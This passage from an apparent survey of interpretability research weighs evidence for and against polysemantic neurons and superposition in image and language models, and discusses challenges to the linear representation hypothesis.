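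The V-shape account contradicts the claim that this neuron is polysemantic. In 2020, Olah and colleagues ruled out a subtle property shared by cats and cars, based on images optimised to excite the neuron. If the V-shape account is right, the neuron should also respond to V shapes in images without cats or cars.

The other example from 2020 was the circuit that spreads a car signal over several dog neurons. If the network were storing the car there in superposition, a later part of the network would have to read the combination of dog neurons as "car". Cammarata says nothing does, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind. This removes an early piece of evidence for representation in superposition, but the theorems and toy models do not depend on it.

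He also returned to InceptionV1's last layer, where almost no neurons had been interpretable. Architectural changes that help deep layers learn made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. The mixed neurons were therefore not an unavoidable result of having too few neurons. Lecomte and colleagues had already shown in a toy model that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for every feature to have its own.

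Cammarata trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller models, neurons covered broader concepts rather than unrelated ones, so a small model might have one neuron for many kinds of car. This differs from the usual picture of superposition but does not contradict the 2022 toy models, which, when they had very little room, also merged features that tend to occur together. A high share of readable neurons also does not rule out further features that the layer represents only as combinations of neurons.

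Cammarata proposes that most of the neurons that still look mixed result from recursive generalization, a process in which a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated.

### Neurons in current language models

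Many current language models use neurons with two sets of input weights, g and u. For an incoming vector x, such a neuron adds

SiLU(g · x) × (u · x) × w

to the residual stream. SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large, so the first factor acts as a gate. When the gate is open, u · x can have either sign, and the neuron adds a positive or negative multiple of its fixed output vector w. Cammarata calls the two signs poles and assesses them separately.

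In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Earlier assessments found far fewer neurons interpretable. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started put the share at only about 1.7% by its most generous measure.

The new percentages depend on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations are included. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool listed "unrelated jobs" for this neuron, but it looked only at the preceding text and so missed that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was the next word. Cammarata himself regards the overall score as a rough guide.

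Even if this estimate is only roughly right, it is hard to reconcile with the sparse construction for universal AND. In the earlier example with 10,000 neurons, each neuron connects to about 100 random features and responds equally to any of the 4,950 pairs among them, so its strong activations would have no common theme. If nearly all neurons in language models have a clear main function, those models probably do not assign features to neurons at random the way this construction does.

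Tigges and colleagues tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On each pass through the model, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero, which raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. They then traced what made each neuron fire and how later neurons used its output, and grouped the results into "modes", or distinct computational roles. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others.

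AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire on a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- When the researchers removed a neuron and simulated its strong activations from the description, they recovered 73% of the recoverable damage.
- Agents used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

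The second test is the most informative because it measures whether a description captures what the model uses the neuron for. A polysemantic neuron could pass the first test. For example, if a neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, a description listing all four would predict its activity well. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, so their results only limit how common polysemanticity can be.

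Random directions are a useful control because sparse activity might also make other directions in the layer look easy to describe. Tigges and colleagues include these baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but the percentages above are absolute scores, not improvements over a random direction.

Earlier evidence suggested that dictionaries might not be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE latents, and used the neurons to trace circuits.

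inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, again allowing the loss to rise by 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, the 7.8% of neurons they kept did not include a shared expert that is always on. Counting it raises the share to about 18%.

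The replication also raises doubts about how selective neurons in mixture-of-experts models are. A router sends each token to particular experts, so an expert's neurons process only part of the text. In two other models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, which suggests that much of the selectivity came from the sorting.

These results are consistent with Cammarata's estimate, because the number of active neurons can rise without any of them being polysemantic. However, they show that readable neurons do not guarantee a short explanation. Fully explaining a single prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model could involve nearly 300,000 neurons, even if every neuron in the model had one clear meaning.

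### Judging neurons by what they write

Most descriptions of neurons concern the inputs that make them fire, but Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on prompts about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, and an automated description of them does not mention John, but the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases.

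Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to interpret the output vectors. They tested their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

This finding contradicts the claim that neurons are polysemantic in what they write, but not the claim that they are polysemantic in what makes them fire. It also counts against some forms of computation in superposition. In the 2022 experiment on absolute values, for example, one neuron served two unrelated outputs, and a second neuron cancelled the resulting error. Neurons that serve unrelated outputs seem to be rare in the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

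But their method might miss more widely shared computations. In the universal AND example, a neuron contributes to thousands of read-offs but supplies only about a hundredth of each. Contributions this small might not show up as recognisable concepts.

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also changed models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons may therefore be a practical alternative to dictionaries for some tasks, whether or not the model also uses superposition.

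### A crowded stream with uncrowded neurons

Linda Linsefors came to doubt superposition in neurons partly because of work repairing the construction for packing many small networks into a large one. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors expects models to store extra features along nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but not in the MLP neurons. This prediction applies to well-trained models at or near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity does not need compression.

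One of Linsefors's four reasons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. In the hand-built test of the packing construction, sharing neurons became worthwhile only when the large network had more than 250 times as many neurons per layer as each small one.

Another reason is that the residual stream needs compression more than the neurons do. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, all 12,288 MLP neurons write to a stream with only 768 dimensions.

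Linsefors also thinks that error correction is probably not worth the extra neurons it needs. In Hänni and colleagues' construction, for example, every second layer only corrects errors, so sharing neurons would have to save more of them than these extra layers use. Linsefors's remaining reason is that VPD found fewer subcomponents than neurons, though a layer can compute many more features than it has subcomponents.

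Apart from the VPD count, these are efficiency arguments, which give reasons to expect training to avoid computation in superposition but do not measure whether it did. They are also not arguments against representation in superposition, which Linsefors expects in the residual stream.

### More facts than neurons

Linsefors also addresses the obvious objection that language models can store more facts than they have neurons. If each fact needed a neuron, some facts would have to share one.

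A fact does not need its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A thousand neurons allow about 166 million combinations of three, so a model could use different combinations for different facts while each neuron keeps an interpretable meaning.

In a small transformer analysed by Turner and colleagues, three paths through the model can together produce an answer that none of them scores highest. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" after "IN", the model has to predict "E". The direct path from the input token gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". But "E" is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly, so it can have the highest total when the model adds their scores.

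The number of weights in a network limits how many facts it can store. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that sets the weights of an MLP, without any training, so that it stores F facts. The MLP needs a number of parameters proportional to F·log F, which is the best possible rate up to a constant. Earlier studies had found that language models store facts at close to this rate.

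Each MLP neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536 weights. For a million facts, log₂ F is about 20, so with the constant set to one there would be room for about 77 facts per neuron. A Hebbian memory adds each association to the same set of weights, so in this construction facts share neurons directly. We therefore cannot tell from the storage rate alone whether a model shares neurons in this way or combines readable neurons.

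Whether combining readable neurons is computation in superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If the features are the concepts that individual neurons add, there need not be more features than neurons. If every fact is a feature, a layer might compute more features than it has neurons, even though each neuron is readable. However, Hänni and colleagues' standard requires that a weighted sum recover every fact to within ε, and switching neurons off does not test this.

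Recognising many facts does not always require superposition, either, as the two neurons that could check any number of athletes' names showed.

### What readable neurons leave unexplained

If most neurons write distinct, readable concepts, representation in superposition becomes more likely. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 16 neurons for every dimension of the residual stream. Their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular, so if most of their concepts are distinct, the stream represents more features than it has dimensions. (The numbers alone do not prove this, because many neurons could write the same concept or mixtures of a smaller set.)

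Other evidence points to interference in the residual stream. Turner and colleagues, who still regard neurons as polysemantic, found the harmful "utions" weight there. The Kempner Institute's *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) describes a method that uses the geometry of a language model's features to predict where interference will cause mistakes. The method finds difficult combinations of concepts without first testing the model on examples of them.

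The error-correction results from Gemma-2-9B are also consistent with Linsefors's position, because filtering out interference is useful in a crowded residual stream whether or not features share neurons.

The case against polysemanticity also has weaknesses. The three neurons for "social security" each responded to unrelated phrases too. Gurnee and colleagues expected to find such phrase detectors mainly in early layers, and Cammarata notes that the share of neurons with a single function varies with depth. A high average share could therefore hide a few layers where neurons are much more polysemantic.

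*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image model, neurons are less complete and less interpretable as explanations than principal components. This challenges the use of neurons as the basic units, but it is not evidence for superposition. Principal components are perpendicular and never outnumber the dimensions, so the result resembles the earlier example in which a rotation alone made two clean features look mixed.

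Automated descriptions can also score well when the units they describe do little, as with SAE latents from random transformers. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) therefore recommends routine use of randomised baselines. The same concern applies to scores for neurons, but less to tests that remove a neuron and measure the effect on the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap both used such tests.

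### Does a direction have a fixed meaning?

John Hewitt questioned the linear representation hypothesis, which most of the theory and sparse dictionaries assume. The hypothesis treats activations as sums of feature values times directions. Chris Olah has described two parts of it: adding two features' vectors represents both features together, and making a vector longer represents a stronger feature.

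In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) tested these ideas with steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that, depending on its length, steered the model towards one of four tasks, such as writing responses with a negative tone. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated third task.

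A few ReLUs are enough to produce similar effects. For a vector of length x, the function

ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

is zero up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, and is zero again from x = 3 onwards. Several functions of this kind can respond to different lengths of the same vector. Likewise, the AND neuron ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) responds only when both features are present, so adding two features can activate something that neither activates alone.

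Hewitt's results contradict the idea that later layers always treat a direction as having one meaning, regardless of its length or what else one adds. They do not show that neurons are polysemantic or that models lack superposition. The theorems also guarantee correct results only for permitted inputs, usually sparse combinations of listed features, and a vector found by an optimiser may fall outside that set.

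One could therefore object that these vectors are unnatural. Hewitt replies that averages of activations and SAE directions are no more natural, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer models better. But the theory is about how a network represents properties of its inputs, so it matters whether ordinary text ever produces activations like these. If it did, and the model treated their different lengths as different features, the results would be much stronger evidence against the theory.

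Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly, but thinks researchers should not rely on this. Nonlinear behavior would be a problem for SAEs because each latent uses the same direction at every strength. A latent that has the expected effect at one strength might have a different effect at twice that strength or when combined with another latent, so researchers need to test the exact intervention they plan to use.
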